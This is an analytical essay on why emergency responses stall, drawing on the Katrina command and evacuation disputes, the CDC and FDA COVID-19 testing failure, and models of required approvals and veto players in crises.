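A White House review counted 21 steps in the Pentagon's process and concluded that critical needs had gone unmet. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that if there were 21 steps, they took 21 seconds. The record supports his claim better from Tuesday onward than before. On Tuesday morning, Pentagon leaders were surprised at how little FEMA was asking for, and they gave Northern Command's commander what the deputy secretary called a "blank check" to move whatever he thought FEMA would need.

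The navy had already sent a helicopter carrier, the USS *Bataan*, to follow the storm. When DHS officials heard on Monday, they were "hopping mad" that it had set out without clear legal authority. The Pentagon assured them that it would not join the response without a proper request. On Tuesday the *Bataan*'s helicopters became the first active-duty aircraft to help with search and rescue, and they eventually rescued or moved more than 2,000 people.

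Later in the week, the Defense Department, in the words of Paul McHale, its assistant secretary for homeland defense, "actually drafted its own requests for assistance and sent them to FEMA". FEMA copied them and sent them back for action. According to *Military Operations*, officials from both departments wrote seven requests worth an estimated $805 million between September 3 and 5, and Rumsfeld approved them on the evening of September 5. Much of the work was already under way. The process was quick, but FEMA's approval had become a formality, because FEMA was copying the Defense Department's requests when it should have been judging what was needed.

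The Defense Department and FEMA still disagree about whether the department turned FEMA down. The department maintains that it refused no request. FEMA officials say that when the department showed in informal talks that it disliked a mission, they didn't submit a request. If so, the lack of written refusals is weak evidence that the department never turned FEMA down.

### Who was supposed to empty the city

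Mayor Ray Nagin did not order a mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until Sunday, less than a day before landfall. Governor Kathleen Blanco had not ordered one either, and President Bush telephoned her that morning to urge her to do so. The evacuation by car still went well. About a million people left Louisiana, and *Pre-Storm Evacuations* reports traffic jams of two to three hours at most, compared with 12 to 15 hours before Hurricane Ivan the previous year.

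Many of the people who stayed behind then needed others to evacuate them. In July, federal, state and local officials had discussed a need for at least 600 buses and 1,200 drivers. But by the day before landfall, their plan for evacuating people after a storm was less than 10 percent finished.

By Tuesday night thousands of people were stranded at the Superdome, a stadium used as a refuge, and several officials could have taken charge of moving them. Early on Wednesday, Brigadier General Gary Jones of the Louisiana National Guard told his superior that his planning staff probably could not handle the job. The superior said he would ask for an active-duty headquarters, but Jones was responsible for the mission until someone relieved him. Jones later said that "no one else ever stepped up to the plate".

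Later that morning Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who commanded the active-duty forces, arrived at the Superdome. FEMA's senior official there, Scott Wells, asked him to lead the evacuation. Honoré said he needed to get his people there first. Another FEMA official, Philip Parr, believed Honoré was already in charge. Parr had finished an evacuation plan with the Louisiana National Guard that morning, then learned that Honoré would use a different one. Blanco had asked the military for help directly, without FEMA's knowledge. Parr said the change kept people waiting another 24 hours, although he was defending his own plan.

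At about 6 p.m., Blanco asked Honoré to coordinate the evacuation of New Orleans. Honoré ordered a brigadier general who had just driven in from Texas to evacuate the city, making him the first person with clear instructions to do so.

### Troops and the dispute over a single commander

Blanco telephoned Bush on Monday and asked for "everything you've got". She later asked for 40,000 troops, but the state never requested large numbers of ground troops through the official route. On Tuesday she told Major General Bennett Landreneau, the head of the Louisiana National Guard, to ask for all available help. He said he passed the request on that day to Honoré and to Lieutenant General Steven Blum, chief of the National Guard Bureau in Washington, but both remembered receiving it on Wednesday. Louisiana could now seek troops through Honoré, Blum, FEMA or an interstate mutual aid compact, with little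 coordination among the four.

At 6:05 p.m. on Wednesday, Major General Richard Rowe, Northern Command's director of operations, emailed Honoré that Governor Blanco wanted federal troops to take over other tasks so that the Guard could concentrate on security in New Orleans. He asked how many troops this would require. Eighteen minutes later, Honoré's staff replied that there were enough Guard soldiers and volunteers. On Thursday, Honoré wrote "PUSH BACK" and said he would show Blanco how many Guard troops were on the way. That afternoon, Rowe reported that Rumsfeld's office and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs agreed on using the Guard as far as possible.

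This was a defensible decision. Guard numbers in Louisiana rose from about 6,500 on Wednesday to 17,400 on Saturday, and Honoré thought that search and rescue needed helicopters and the evacuation needed buses. The failure was that nobody clearly told Blanco no. Her request had gone to several people at once, so no single office had to answer it. State officials had also seen a three-star general arrive and assumed that his troops were close behind. The military's position was not entirely consistent, either. On the Thursday of the "push back" email, Honoré urged a Marine general to come as fast as he could, and by Friday he thought that more active-duty ground troops would help.

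Meanwhile, officials argued about who should command the Guard. The Constitution gives governors command of their state's forces and the President command of the federal ones. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from police work, but Guard soldiers under a governor may do it. If the President had taken over Louisiana's Guard, its soldiers might have had to stop policing the city unless he invoked the Insurrection Act, which allows federal troops to enforce the law in some emergencies. Blanco gave this as her reason for refusing to give up command, and Blum advised her on Thursday that she could get more federal help without doing so.

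The word "federalize" added to the confusion. William Lokey, FEMA's coordinating officer in Louisiana, urged Brown to federalize the response, but later admitted, "I don't exactly know what I meant." He had wanted somebody who could manage a disaster that large to take over.

Bush raised the question of command with Blanco aboard Air Force One on Friday, September 2. At 11:32 that night the White House faxed her a proposal to make Honoré an officer of the Louisiana National Guard as well, with a letter ready for her to send. He would answer to Blanco for the Guard and to the President for federal troops. The government had used such "dual-hat" commanders at a summit and two party conventions in 2004, but those commanders had been Guard officers. Blanco declined just before 9 a.m. on Saturday. The House committee concluded that the Guard would have stayed under state control, but the Senate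 committee found that the federal chain of command would have prevailed in a conflict, so Blanco had grounds for seeing the proposal as a loss of control.

About two hours later, Bush announced the deployment of 7,200 troops. They had been ready on Friday, which raises the question of whether he held them back to pressure Governor Blanco. The White House and the governor's office both denied that he had. Myers told the Senate committee that, from a military perspective, it was necessary to settle the command structure before sending a large force. The White House refused to let the committee interview its staff, so the committee could not resolve the question. If the dispute delayed the troops, it probably did so by about a day.

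Having two commands caused some duplication. The 82nd Airborne Division, for example, moved into a sector that the Guard was already patrolling. But two days after the refusal, Northern Command's commander said he was satisfied with the arrangement. McHale, who had recommended the single commander, later said he was glad his recommendation had not been adopted, because it would have put an officer in the middle of a dispute between a president and a governor.

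### How much of the delay came from unclear ownership

McHale called the Defense Department's response the largest and fastest civil support mission in the nation's history. It involved 72,000 people in uniform, about 50,000 of them in the National Guard. They moved quickly once they had orders, and the commander of the 82nd Airborne reached New Orleans seven hours after Bush's announcement. Distance had therefore not kept his troops away in the days before the order, which makes that delay harder to excuse.

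The causes of delay changed over the week. Between Saturday's forecast and Monday's landfall, communications worked and the warnings were good, but Chertoff made no decision and no one took charge of the post-storm evacuation. Waiting for more certainty made little sense, since parking buses outside the region would have cost little if the storm had turned.

From landfall until Tuesday morning, poor information was the main problem. Floodwater forced the Louisiana National Guard out of its headquarters, telephones failed, and Pentagon officials who relied on television went to bed believing that New Orleans had "dodged a bullet". Even then, a push system, which sends aid without waiting for requests, would have helped. After Hurricane Andrew, federal auditors had advised agencies not to wait for accurate assessments before sending aid that people obviously needed.

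The flood was obvious by Tuesday, but buses did not arrive in large numbers until Thursday, partly because somebody had to find them and their drivers. As a rough estimate, poor information and lost communications account for about one of the five days between Saturday's forecast and Thursday's buses. Finding and moving the buses accounts for one or two more, and the rest went to decisions that were made late or that nobody took responsibility for. The delay in sending ground troops owed more to confusion over who was requesting them from whom, and to disagreement about whether Louisiana needed them.

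Critics have also blamed the extra layer that DHS's creation put between FEMA and the President, an arrangement Congress changed in 2006. But the Coast Guard and the states sending help through the mutual aid compact moved quickly within the same system. Mississippi also had the same President, Secretary and two military chains of command. Governor Haley Barbour saw no need for federal troops, and the active-duty units that came coordinated with the Mississippi National Guard and accepted a supporting role. Mississippi had no large city under water, and it still nearly ran out of food before the military flew in about 50,000 cases of meals. Even so, its experience suggests that divided command does less harm when those involved agree on who is leading.

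## Reliance on a single approved test in the first months of COVID-19

Unlike officials after Katrina, who disagreed about who was in charge, the agencies responsible for COVID-19 testing mostly agreed on their roles when the disease reached the United States in January 2020. But their plan depended on one test, and when it failed, no one was responsible for finding another.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually designs the first American test for a new disease. It sends kits to state and local public health laboratories, which test patients' samples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which tests laboratories may use, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies the laboratories. Commercial manufacturers supply the large number of tests that a pandemic requires.

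All three agencies belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), then led by Secretary Alex Azar, but "no single Federal entity" oversaw emergency testing as a whole, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics*. The agencies had set up the Tri-Agency Task Force in 2019, and it first met about COVID-19 on January 15, 2020. It dealt only with how laboratories use tests that FDA has already authorized, not with developing, making or distributing them.

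### From the genome to mass testing

The dates below come mainly from the inspector general and The Washington Post's *Inside the coronavirus testing failure* (2020). The later testing figures come from Fink and Baker (2020) in the *New York Times*, KFF Health News and National Geographic (2020).

| Date in 2020 | Event | Testing volume |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | China publishes the virus's genome | |
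| January 20 | CDC confirms the first US case, near Seattle | Only CDC can test |
| January 31 | Azar declares a public health emergency | |
| February 4 | FDA authorizes CDC's test | |
| February 8 | New York City's laboratory cannot get the kit to work | |
| February 10–12 | CDC tells FDA that 10 laboratories, then 26, have problems | 2,009 tests since the start |
| February 21 | FDA learns how few public health laboratories are testing | Seven laboratories, plus CDC |
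| February 24 | The public health laboratories appeal to FDA | |
| February 26 | FDA lets them leave out a faulty component | |
| February 28 | CDC distributes corrected kits | |
| February 29 | FDA lets other qualified laboratories use their own tests | |
| March 2–4 | The University of Washington starts testing patients | 30 on the first day, 202 two days later |
| About March 10 | | About 8,500 specimens since the start |
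| Mid-March | Two large manufacturers, Roche and Thermo Fisher, win authorization | Capacity for over 36,000 people a day |
| Late March | FDA has authorized 23 tests by March 31 | Over 831,000 people since the start |

Only about 17,000 of the tests in the last row, or about 2 percent, took place in the first two months, through March 14. South Korea could test roughly 10,000 people a day from late February.

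### How CDC came to ship a bad kit

Technicians in New York City ran CDC's new test kit on distilled water and got a signal much like the one for the virus. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes how CDC produced the kit.

CDC gave the work to a small research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. The agency was using a draft response framework that it did not finalize until 2022. Neither the draft nor CDC's general emergency plan covered test kits, and the laboratory had no written procedure for making them. Its lead scientist had to write one while developing the kit, starting from the influenza laboratory's instructions.

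The lead scientist asked for about 20 extra people on January 15 and got about 13, some of them part-time. Colleagues remembered the scientist pleading with other parts of CDC for help. Some thought those units had refused because they were trying to "keep their own teams together".

CDC was also short of laboratory space. Another of its laboratories was making the kit's reagents, the chemicals that detect the virus. That laboratory would not normally make viral material at the same time, because a trace of it in the reagents can make a clean sample test positive. But the developers needed viral material to check the test, and outside suppliers could not start for at least two weeks, so the laboratory agreed under pressure to make both. In 2021, CDC investigators concluded that contamination during manufacturing had caused some false positives and that a design flaw may have caused others.

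Quality control should have caught the fault, but the scientists were using two incompatible document systems and ended up with about four versions of the quality-control procedures. They checked the first batch against standards that differed from those in the application to FDA. CDC then shipped kits before it finished checking them.

No one senior supervised the technical work. In the early weeks, one of CDC's centers ran the response, and its managers asked the laboratory about timelines. They said they trusted the scientists because most of the center's leaders were not scientists themselves. On January 21 the whole agency took over the response and set up a laboratory task force, but the task force only passed progress reports between the scientists and CDC's leaders. More people were now asking when the kit would be ready, but none of them was responsible for checking that it worked.

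The inspector general concluded only that these weaknesses "may have contributed" to the failure. CDC also worked fast by its past standards and had a usable kit within two months of the genome's publication.

### What FDA did not know

FDA authorized CDC's test one day after receiving the complete application. CDC sent kits to 110 public health laboratories, and 26 had reported problems by February 12. FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing, but the lack of problem reports from the other 84 did not show that they were.

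The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) explains why FDA did not know how few laboratories were testing. FDA deals with test developers rather than the laboratories that run the tests, so it had no regular contact with the laboratories whose kits had failed. It learned from news reports that testing was lower than expected, and on February 21 it asked CDC how many laboratories were testing. CDC's answer of seven public health laboratories "surprised FDA". CDC added that these seven and its own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

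CDC's testing criteria may have made that answer look reasonable. Until February 27, the agency gave priority to people who had traveled to an affected area or had contact with a known patient. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger et al., 2020) reports that all 59 cases confirmed in the United States between January 19 and that date fit one of these descriptions. Testing mostly these groups was unlikely to reveal spread among other people, so the low number of cases was weak evidence that the country needed few tests.

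FDA also misread the lack of completed applications from other developers. By February 20 it was in discussions with dozens of them, but none had completed a formal application. The Washington Post reported that officials took this as a sign of limited ability or interest. Letters from laboratories later showed that many had not known they could apply.

### How declaring an emergency tightened the rules

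Hospitals and universities often develop tests for use in their own laboratories. FDA maintains that it has the power to regulate these tests, but in normal times it mostly leaves them alone.

In an emergency, FDA can issue an emergency use authorization, which lets people use a medical product on weaker evidence than full approval requires. The developer has to show that the product "may be effective", while full approval requires reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Applying is also less work for manufacturers. An emergency application runs to 100 to 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval, according to *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

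Hospital laboratories, however, normally file nothing with FDA, so the same application added an approval step for them. FDA expected them to obtain this approval because officials feared that poor tests would undermine the response. The agency had taken the same position in six earlier emergencies, including the H1N1 and Zika outbreaks, so the burden on laboratories was predictable. But a person familiar with the emergency declaration told The Washington Post that FDA's career staff had not warned Azar about that burden.

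Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, started buying supplies for a test on January 16. He spent more than 100 hours on his application and emailed it to FDA in February. An official replied that FDA had not received the formal submission, which Greninger had to copy onto a disk and mail to its Document Control Center. FDA says it still reviewed his emailed data promptly, found them insufficient, and then changed how it receives applications. The Mayo Clinic assigned a third of its 15-person test team to work only on FDA's paperwork and data requirements.

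Besides completing the paperwork, developers had to obtain samples of the virus to show that their tests worked, and few American hospitals had seen a case. Of the 226 developers who answered the inspector general's survey question about this, 173 said such material was at least somewhat challenging to obtain. FDA told GAO that until the end of February, only CDC had sent it clinical validation data.

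When FDA lifted the requirement for prior authorization on February 29, it also recommended using fewer patient samples and more artificial ones. Seven laboratories notified FDA in the following week that they would begin testing, and 65 had done so by late March. An earlier change would therefore have helped a few well-prepared laboratories at first, though others might have prepared sooner if they had expected permission to test.

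### The Seattle Flu Study

The Seattle Flu Study, located near the first US case, already had what it needed to look for the virus. For months it had been collecting nasal swabs from people around Puget Sound with respiratory symptoms. Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist, wanted to test the swabs for the coronavirus, and Washington State's epidemiologist supported her.

Fink and Baker traced her requests through the three agencies. A CDC officer replied on February 16 that the team "would have to check with F.D.A." FDA could not approve the test because the study's research laboratory had no clinical certificate under CMS's rules, and getting one could take months. The people who gave swabs had also not agreed to this use. Each objection was based on rules that protect patients, but no official handling the request could waive all of them. CDC had announced on February 14 that it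 would begin surveillance testing in five cities, including Seattle. ProPublica reported about two weeks later that the testing had not started.

On February 25 Chu's team began testing without permission. It soon found the virus in a teenager who had not traveled and had no link to a known case. The researchers were not supposed to share the result, but they told local health officials, and the state laboratory confirmed it the next morning. Later that day, federal officials told Chu to stop testing.

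A day later they partly relented, allowing the team to test new samples if participants signed a new consent form, but not the thousands already in its freezers. On March 2 the university's ethics board concluded that it would be unethical not to test and report results. A week later, state regulators enforcing the federal certification rules told the laboratory to stop again.

The unauthorized result changed policy. Researchers compared the teenager's virus with the one from the first US case and inferred that the virus had probably been spreading locally for weeks. Officials in Seattle then quickly introduced social distancing, and CDC changed its testing criteria to include more people who had not traveled.

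The researchers told Fink and Baker that they could have raised the alarm sooner, and later testing allows a rough estimate of how long the refusals delayed them. Bedford and colleagues, who included Chu and others from the study, tested 5,270 of its samples collected between January 1 and February 20, and all were negative. The first positive sample dates from February 21, about a week before the teenager's result. Permission in January would therefore have brought the discovery forward by roughly a week, unless the study had also collected many more swabs.

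However, the researchers estimated that the local outbreak was doubling every 3.4 days, so it would have been about a quarter of the size a week earlier.

### The case for caution

The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, answered the public health laboratories' appeal on February 26. According to Fink and Baker, he warned that wrong results could seriously harm public health and invited the laboratories to apply for authorization.

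Arithmetic supports his concern. FDA recommended that laboratory tests detect at least 95 percent of infections and give a false positive for no more than 2 percent of uninfected people. If a laboratory uses a test that just meets this standard on 10,000 people, 10 of whom are infected, it will detect nine or ten of the infections and get about 200 false positives. A worse test would add hundreds more. When a disease is rare, a second laboratory therefore has to confirm positive results, as the state laboratory did for the teenager in Seattle.

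Events after February 29 also give some support to the cautious view. Of the first seven laboratories to use the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. When FDA later analyzed 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests, it found such problems in 82.

The worst results came from FDA's March 16 policy of letting companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without applying for authorization. By the end of April, 164 antibody tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their products could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval. FDA started requiring applications in May, and its officials later called the March policy "flawed".

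FDA was also slow to end its leniency towards diagnostic tests. GAO found that at the end of September 2021, developers could still offer 370 tests that FDA had not reviewed, although FDA had authorized 412 by then. FDA had not decided in advance when the exception would end.

This evidence is much stronger against the antibody policy than against letting hospitals test in February. Antibody tests could not have filled the testing gap, because they don't diagnose a current infection. Some of the laboratories with validation problems had only submitted inadequate data, so their tests may have been accurate. Nobody knows how many patients received a wrong result.

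FDA had authorized CDC's test, but its review did not catch the bad kit either. The contamination was in the manufactured reagents, and public health laboratories discovered the fault because they had to verify each kit before using it on patients. The February 29 policy kept a similar safeguard by requiring laboratories to validate their own tests before using them and to apply to FDA within 15 business days.

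But three weeks passed between the first failed kit and that policy. At the growth rate estimated for Seattle, an outbreak becomes about 70 times larger in that time. That figure overstates the harm from the delay, because there were so few infections in early February that more testing might have found none. The main loss was probably preparation time. The University of Washington's laboratory went from testing 30 patients on its first day to more than 2,800 a day, and an earlier start would have let it expand while the outbreak was small. Shortages of swabs and chemicals in March would have limited the gain.

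The FDA should probably have opened testing to qualified hospital and university laboratories around February 12, when it knew that 26 public laboratories had problems. It could have required outside confirmation of positive results and set a date for reviewing the policy.

### A bad kit and no fallback

The bad kit was a technical failure, and faulty batches are common enough that laboratories have to check for them. The institutional failure was that a single faulty product could stop most of the country's testing. The inspector general found that there was "no Federal plan to fill the gap in testing" if CDC's test failed. Several substitutes were possible, but officials had to arrange each one after the failure.

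| Possible fallback | What it required | When it became available |
|---|---|---|
| Run CDC's test without the component that failed most often | Data from CDC and a change to its authorization | February 26 |
| Have outside companies make CDC's test | FDA's approval of the manufacturers | February 27, in small numbers; millions in March |
| Use a state laboratory's own test | An emergency authorization | February 29, for New York |
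| Let hospitals and universities use their own tests | A change in FDA's enforcement policy | February 29 |
| Import the German-designed test that the World Health Organization was distributing | An agreement, and authorization from FDA | Never; the organization knew of no talks about it |

The lack of a plan delayed the decision to drop N3, a component of the test meant to detect related viruses in case the new one mutated. Many public laboratories realized that the test might work without N3, but they could use the test only as FDA had authorized it. On February 16, FDA and CDC officials discussed dropping N3. FDA agreed ten days later, after CDC supplied data showing that results would not suffer. Part of that delay was reasonable, because a few laboratories had reported trouble with a second component and CDC had still not found the cause.

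Even a perfect kit would not have given the country enough tests. Public health laboratories have other duties, such as testing water and food, and have never had the capacity for a pandemic. The country was always going to need hospital and commercial laboratories, so FDA and CDC had reason to help them prepare even while the agencies believed the kit would work.

FDA could legally open testing to more laboratories, and did so on February 29, but its usual job was to judge the applications it received. CDC was responsible for supplying an early test but could not authorize anyone else's. Azar led the federal health response and oversaw both agencies, so he came closest to owning the decision. Below him, nobody had the duty to notice that the plan had failed and start another. Brett Giroir, whom the administration put in charge of testing on March 12, later told The Washington Post that "there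 needed to be a higher level of leadership and organization."

Azar's office stepped in on February 27. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, told Azar's chief of staff, Brian Harrison, that FDA urgently needed to approve new tests faster. At noon Harrison held a conference call with FDA, CDC and other agencies and told them to produce a new plan before they left the meeting. Officials worked on a plan into that evening. Two days later FDA, which had known about the faulty kits since February 10, announced the new policy. The call was not the only reason for the change, because pressure had been building all week.

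## Required approvals and veto players as causes of delay

American hospital laboratories needed one extra approval to test for COVID-19, and that requirement held many of them back. Other emergency actions need several approvals. But if General Myers was right that the Pentagon's 21 steps after Katrina took 21 seconds, cutting steps would save little time.

### Seventy agreements

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known calculation about approvals in *Implementation* (1973), their book about a federal jobs program in Oakland, California. They counted 70 agreements that the program needed. If each agreement independently has a 99 percent chance of being obtained, the chance of obtaining all of them is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls below 3 percent.

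But the calculation treats every refusal as final, and people who are turned down usually come back with a new offer. If a planner can try twice for each agreement, with a 95 percent chance each time, only one agreement in 400 fails for good, and the chance of obtaining all 70 rises from 3 percent to 84 percent. Planners can also bundle several agreements, or win over an influential official first so that others follow. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, added that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one kind of program.

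Renegotiation takes time, which matters more in an emergency than in a jobs program. If each of the 70 approvals has a 95 percent chance of being granted on the first attempt, the planner should expect three or four refusals, each requiring another round of talks. Persistence turns failure into delay, but in a flood, delay may do about as much harm as failure.

### Eight approvals in a row or all at once

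If an action needs eight approvals that take six hours each on average, and officials deal with them one after another, the action starts after 48 hours on average. If all eight officials receive the request at once, the wait depends on the slowest.

A common assumption is that waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Most answers then come fairly quickly, a few take very long, and the chance of an answer in the next hour stays the same however long the request has been waiting. With eight requests open, the first answer arrives after 6/8 of an hour on average, the next takes another 6/7 of an hour, and so on until the last official, who takes another six hours. Getting all eight answers therefore takes about 16 hours on average.

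A deadline shortens the wait further if silence counts as consent once it has passed:

| How officials handle the eight approvals | Average time | Chance of finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 48 hours | 5% |
| One after another, with a six-hour deadline for each | 30 hours | 15% |
| All at once | 16 hours | 86% |
| All at once, with a six-hour deadline | No more than 6 hours | 100% |

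The number of approvals is the same in every row. Some approvals have to wait for others, since a lawyer can't clear an order that the operations staff are still writing. When approvals must happen in sequence and one official is likely to refuse, the planner should ask that official first, because a refusal wastes six hours at the first stage and 48 at the last.

### What extra approvals buy

Approvals also stop bad plans. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) and *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared hierarchies, in which a proposal has to pass every level, with "polyarchies", in which any one manager can approve it alone. Hierarchies accept fewer bad proposals but also reject more good ones.

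Suppose each official approves 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones. If five officials must all agree, 59 percent of the good proposals pass (0.9⁵) and only 0.03 percent of the bad ones (0.2⁵). The table applies several rules to 1,000 proposals, half of them good. In the column for equal stakes, each accepted good proposal counts as +1 and each accepted bad one as −1.

| Who must approve | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Net value, equal stakes | Net value if a bad proposal does 10 times the harm | Net value if a good proposal does 10 times the good |
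|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two officials | 495 | 180 | 315 | −1,305 | 4,770 |
| One official | 450 | 100 | 350 | −550 | 4,400 |
| Both of two | 405 | 20 | 385 | 205 | 4,030 |
| All of three | 365 | 4 | 361 | 325 | 3,641 |
| All of five | 295 | 0.2 | 295 | 294 | 2,952 |
| Any four of five | 459 | 3 | 456 | 426 | 4,589 |
| Any three of five | 496 | 29 | 467 | 206 | 4,928 |

When approving a bad proposal would do as much harm as rejecting a good one, requiring a second approval improves the result, but requiring a third makes it worse. A third is worth requiring when a bad proposal would be a disaster. When a good proposal would save many lives, letting either of two officials approve it is better than requiring both to.

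The problem is requiring all five people to agree, rather than consulting five. If four approvals are enough, slightly more bad proposals get through, but the net value is higher in all three cases. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991), a simple majority is the best rule for a committee if good and bad proposals balance out and members are equally prone to both kinds of error. With such members, unanimity is best only when the proposals are very poor and the committee is very small.

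These results assume that officials judge independently. Five officials who read the same memo will tend to make the same mistakes, so the later approvals stop fewer bad proposals but take just as long. Each official may also be less strict. Sah points out that a manager who can approve a project alone should set a higher standard, because nobody will check it afterwards. By the same logic, an official with four more checks to come has some reason to let a doubtful proposal through, which is how diffused responsibility can weaken a long chain of approvals. The table also leaves out time. As Sah notes, coordination almost always adds delay, which probably does more harm when conditions are changing fast.

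### When the people who must agree want different things

Officials who check an order for legality or cost usually share a goal, but veto players, such as the parties in a coalition government, often do not. *Institutions and Investors* (MacIntyre, 2001) explains the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory that the more veto players there are and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept.

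Suppose a government spends $50 billion on some purpose and two coalition parties must agree to any change. One wants to spend $60 billion and the other $70 billion. Each accepts any figure closer to its ideal than the current one, so the first accepts up to $70 billion and the second up to $90 billion. They can agree on anything between $50 billion and $70 billion. Adding a third party that wants $65 billion makes no difference, because it accepts everything in that range. But if the third party wants $40 billion instead, it blocks every increase, so the number of parties alone doesn't show whether a coalition can agree to spend more.

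A crisis can end the deadlock even if all the parties remain. If an earthquake raises each party's preferred amount by $40 billion, even the most reluctant of the three now wants $80 billion and will accept up to $110 billion. All three prefer any figure in that range to doing nothing.

Parties whose approval is required may agree that action is needed and still delay, because they disagree about which figure to choose or who should pay. In 1991 the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen described this as a war of attrition. In their model, rival groups know that a painful reform has to come, and everyone suffers while it is delayed, but the group that gives in first bears the larger share of the cost. No group knows exactly how much the delay hurts the others, so each has a reason to hold out longer.

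A simplified version shows what sets the length of the delay. Two parties each lose *c* for every day without a decision, and the one that gives in pays an extra *L*. Holding out for another day costs *c* and saves *L* if the other side gives in that day. If the chance of that is *h*, the two balance when

*hL* = *c*, and therefore *h* = *c*/*L*.

If a day's delay costs each of two parties $1 million and giving in costs $30 million, each party has a 1 in 30 chance of giving in on any day, and the deadlock lasts about 15 days on average. Halving the daily loss doubles this to 30 days. At the original daily loss, having six parties instead of two, any of which could end the deadlock by paying, lengthens it only to 25 days. Delay therefore depends heavily on how much the parties lose by waiting compared with giving in, as it did when euro area governments argued over who should pay for rescues.

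### Four governments in the Asian financial crisis

MacIntyre tested a version of veto player theory on the Asian financial crisis, which began when Thailand's currency collapsed on July 2, 1997. He argued that investors fear that a government with many veto players may be unable to change a failing policy, and that a government with only one may change policy too easily. The risk should be lowest somewhere in between.

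| Country | Veto players | Policy during the crisis | Fall in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least six (the parties in the governing coalition) | Rigid | Severe |
| Philippines | Three (the president and both chambers of Congress) | Slow to change but not stuck | Smallest of the four |
| Malaysia | One (the ruling coalition, dominated by one party) | Volatile | Severe |
| Indonesia | One (President Suharto) | Very volatile | Largest of the four |

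Thailand's government knew of the danger months before the collapse. Prime Minister Chavalit Yongchaiyudh had taken office in late 1996 promising tough economic measures. His finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, wanted to cut spending and clean up the country's 91 finance companies, many of which had lent heavily to a failing property market. The cabinet approved a first round of cuts, but when the economy worsened and Amnuay asked for more, his colleagues resisted because the cuts threatened road and construction projects they valued. A prime minister who overrode a coalition partner risked losing his majority. On March 3, 1997, Amnuay suspended trading in financial shares and gave the ten weakest finance companies 60 days to raise more capital, but the shares fell heavily when trading resumed.

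Thailand's parties differed little in ideology but fought over who would get public money, so the case looks more like a war of attrition than like the spending example above, in which the parties wanted different policies.

The Philippines did best even though *Euromoney* had given it the lowest credit rating of the four in September 1996, 62 out of 100 against 71 to 80 for the others. This makes it harder to explain the results by the countries' starting positions. But a U-shaped curve can fit four countries fairly easily, and MacIntyre wrote that "nothing can be strongly demonstrated here". The count of veto players also depends on judgment. The Philippine Congress had about six parties too, but he counted each chamber as one veto player because the president needed only a majority, from any mix of parties. He also measured how far investment fell, not how long governments took to decide.

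Pepinsky (2017) notes in *Capital Mobility and Coalitional Politics* that neither Indonesia nor Malaysia had substantive checks on its leader, yet the two responded to the crisis in radically different ways. The number of veto players may indicate how easily a government can act, but not what it will do. Pepinsky seeks to explain the difference through the political coalitions that kept each regime in power.

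### How fast countries locked down in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test on a much larger scale whether checks on leaders cause delay, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few months. In *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, Wehner and Hallerberg (2025) compared 188 countries and found that democracies imposed lockdowns faster than autocracies, the opposite of what we would expect if checks caused delay. Whether the leader was a woman, a scientist or a populist made little difference. Countries whose health minister was a doctor were less likely to lock down, perhaps because the minister's expertise helped hesitant leaders justify waiting.

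Other studies disagree about the effect of political systems. *Lockdown Responses to COVID-19* found that political rights and civil liberties could not explain when countries locked down. Both it and *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which covers 124 countries, found that countries with weak health systems moved quickly. The 124-country study also found that countries with more elderly people started sooner, but *Lockdown Responses to COVID-19* found no such difference.

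Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure delay. The 124-country study measures it from the first confirmed case or the first death. A country that tests few people will find its first case late, so its response can look quick even if the virus has been spreading for weeks. By this measure, the American testing failure would have made the United States look faster than it was.

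Whether a country is a democracy is also a poor measure of how many veto players it has. Some democracies have one ruling party and a weak upper house, while others need the consent of several parties, two chambers and regional governments. Elections may also make leaders act faster if they fear that voters will blame them for deaths. The result from 188 countries therefore counts against the claim that autocracies decide faster, but it doesn't show that required approvals cause no delay.

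Comparisons among democracies address more directly whether veto players cause delay. Jahn (2023), in *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies*, found that during the first wave veto players mattered little when governments imposed restrictions but a good deal when they lifted them. Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, used daily data on how strict the rules were in 26 European democracies. They found that political factors explained almost nothing in the first wave. In later waves, governments split among more parties had looser rules, while governments facing a divided opposition had stricter ones.

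The two studies conflict on party politics. Jahn found that left-wing governments introduced faster and tougher lockdowns in the first wave, whereas Plümper and Neumayer found no systematic effect of party in that wave and stricter rules under right-wing prime ministers later. But both found that the number of parties or institutions whose consent mattered had little influence at the start.

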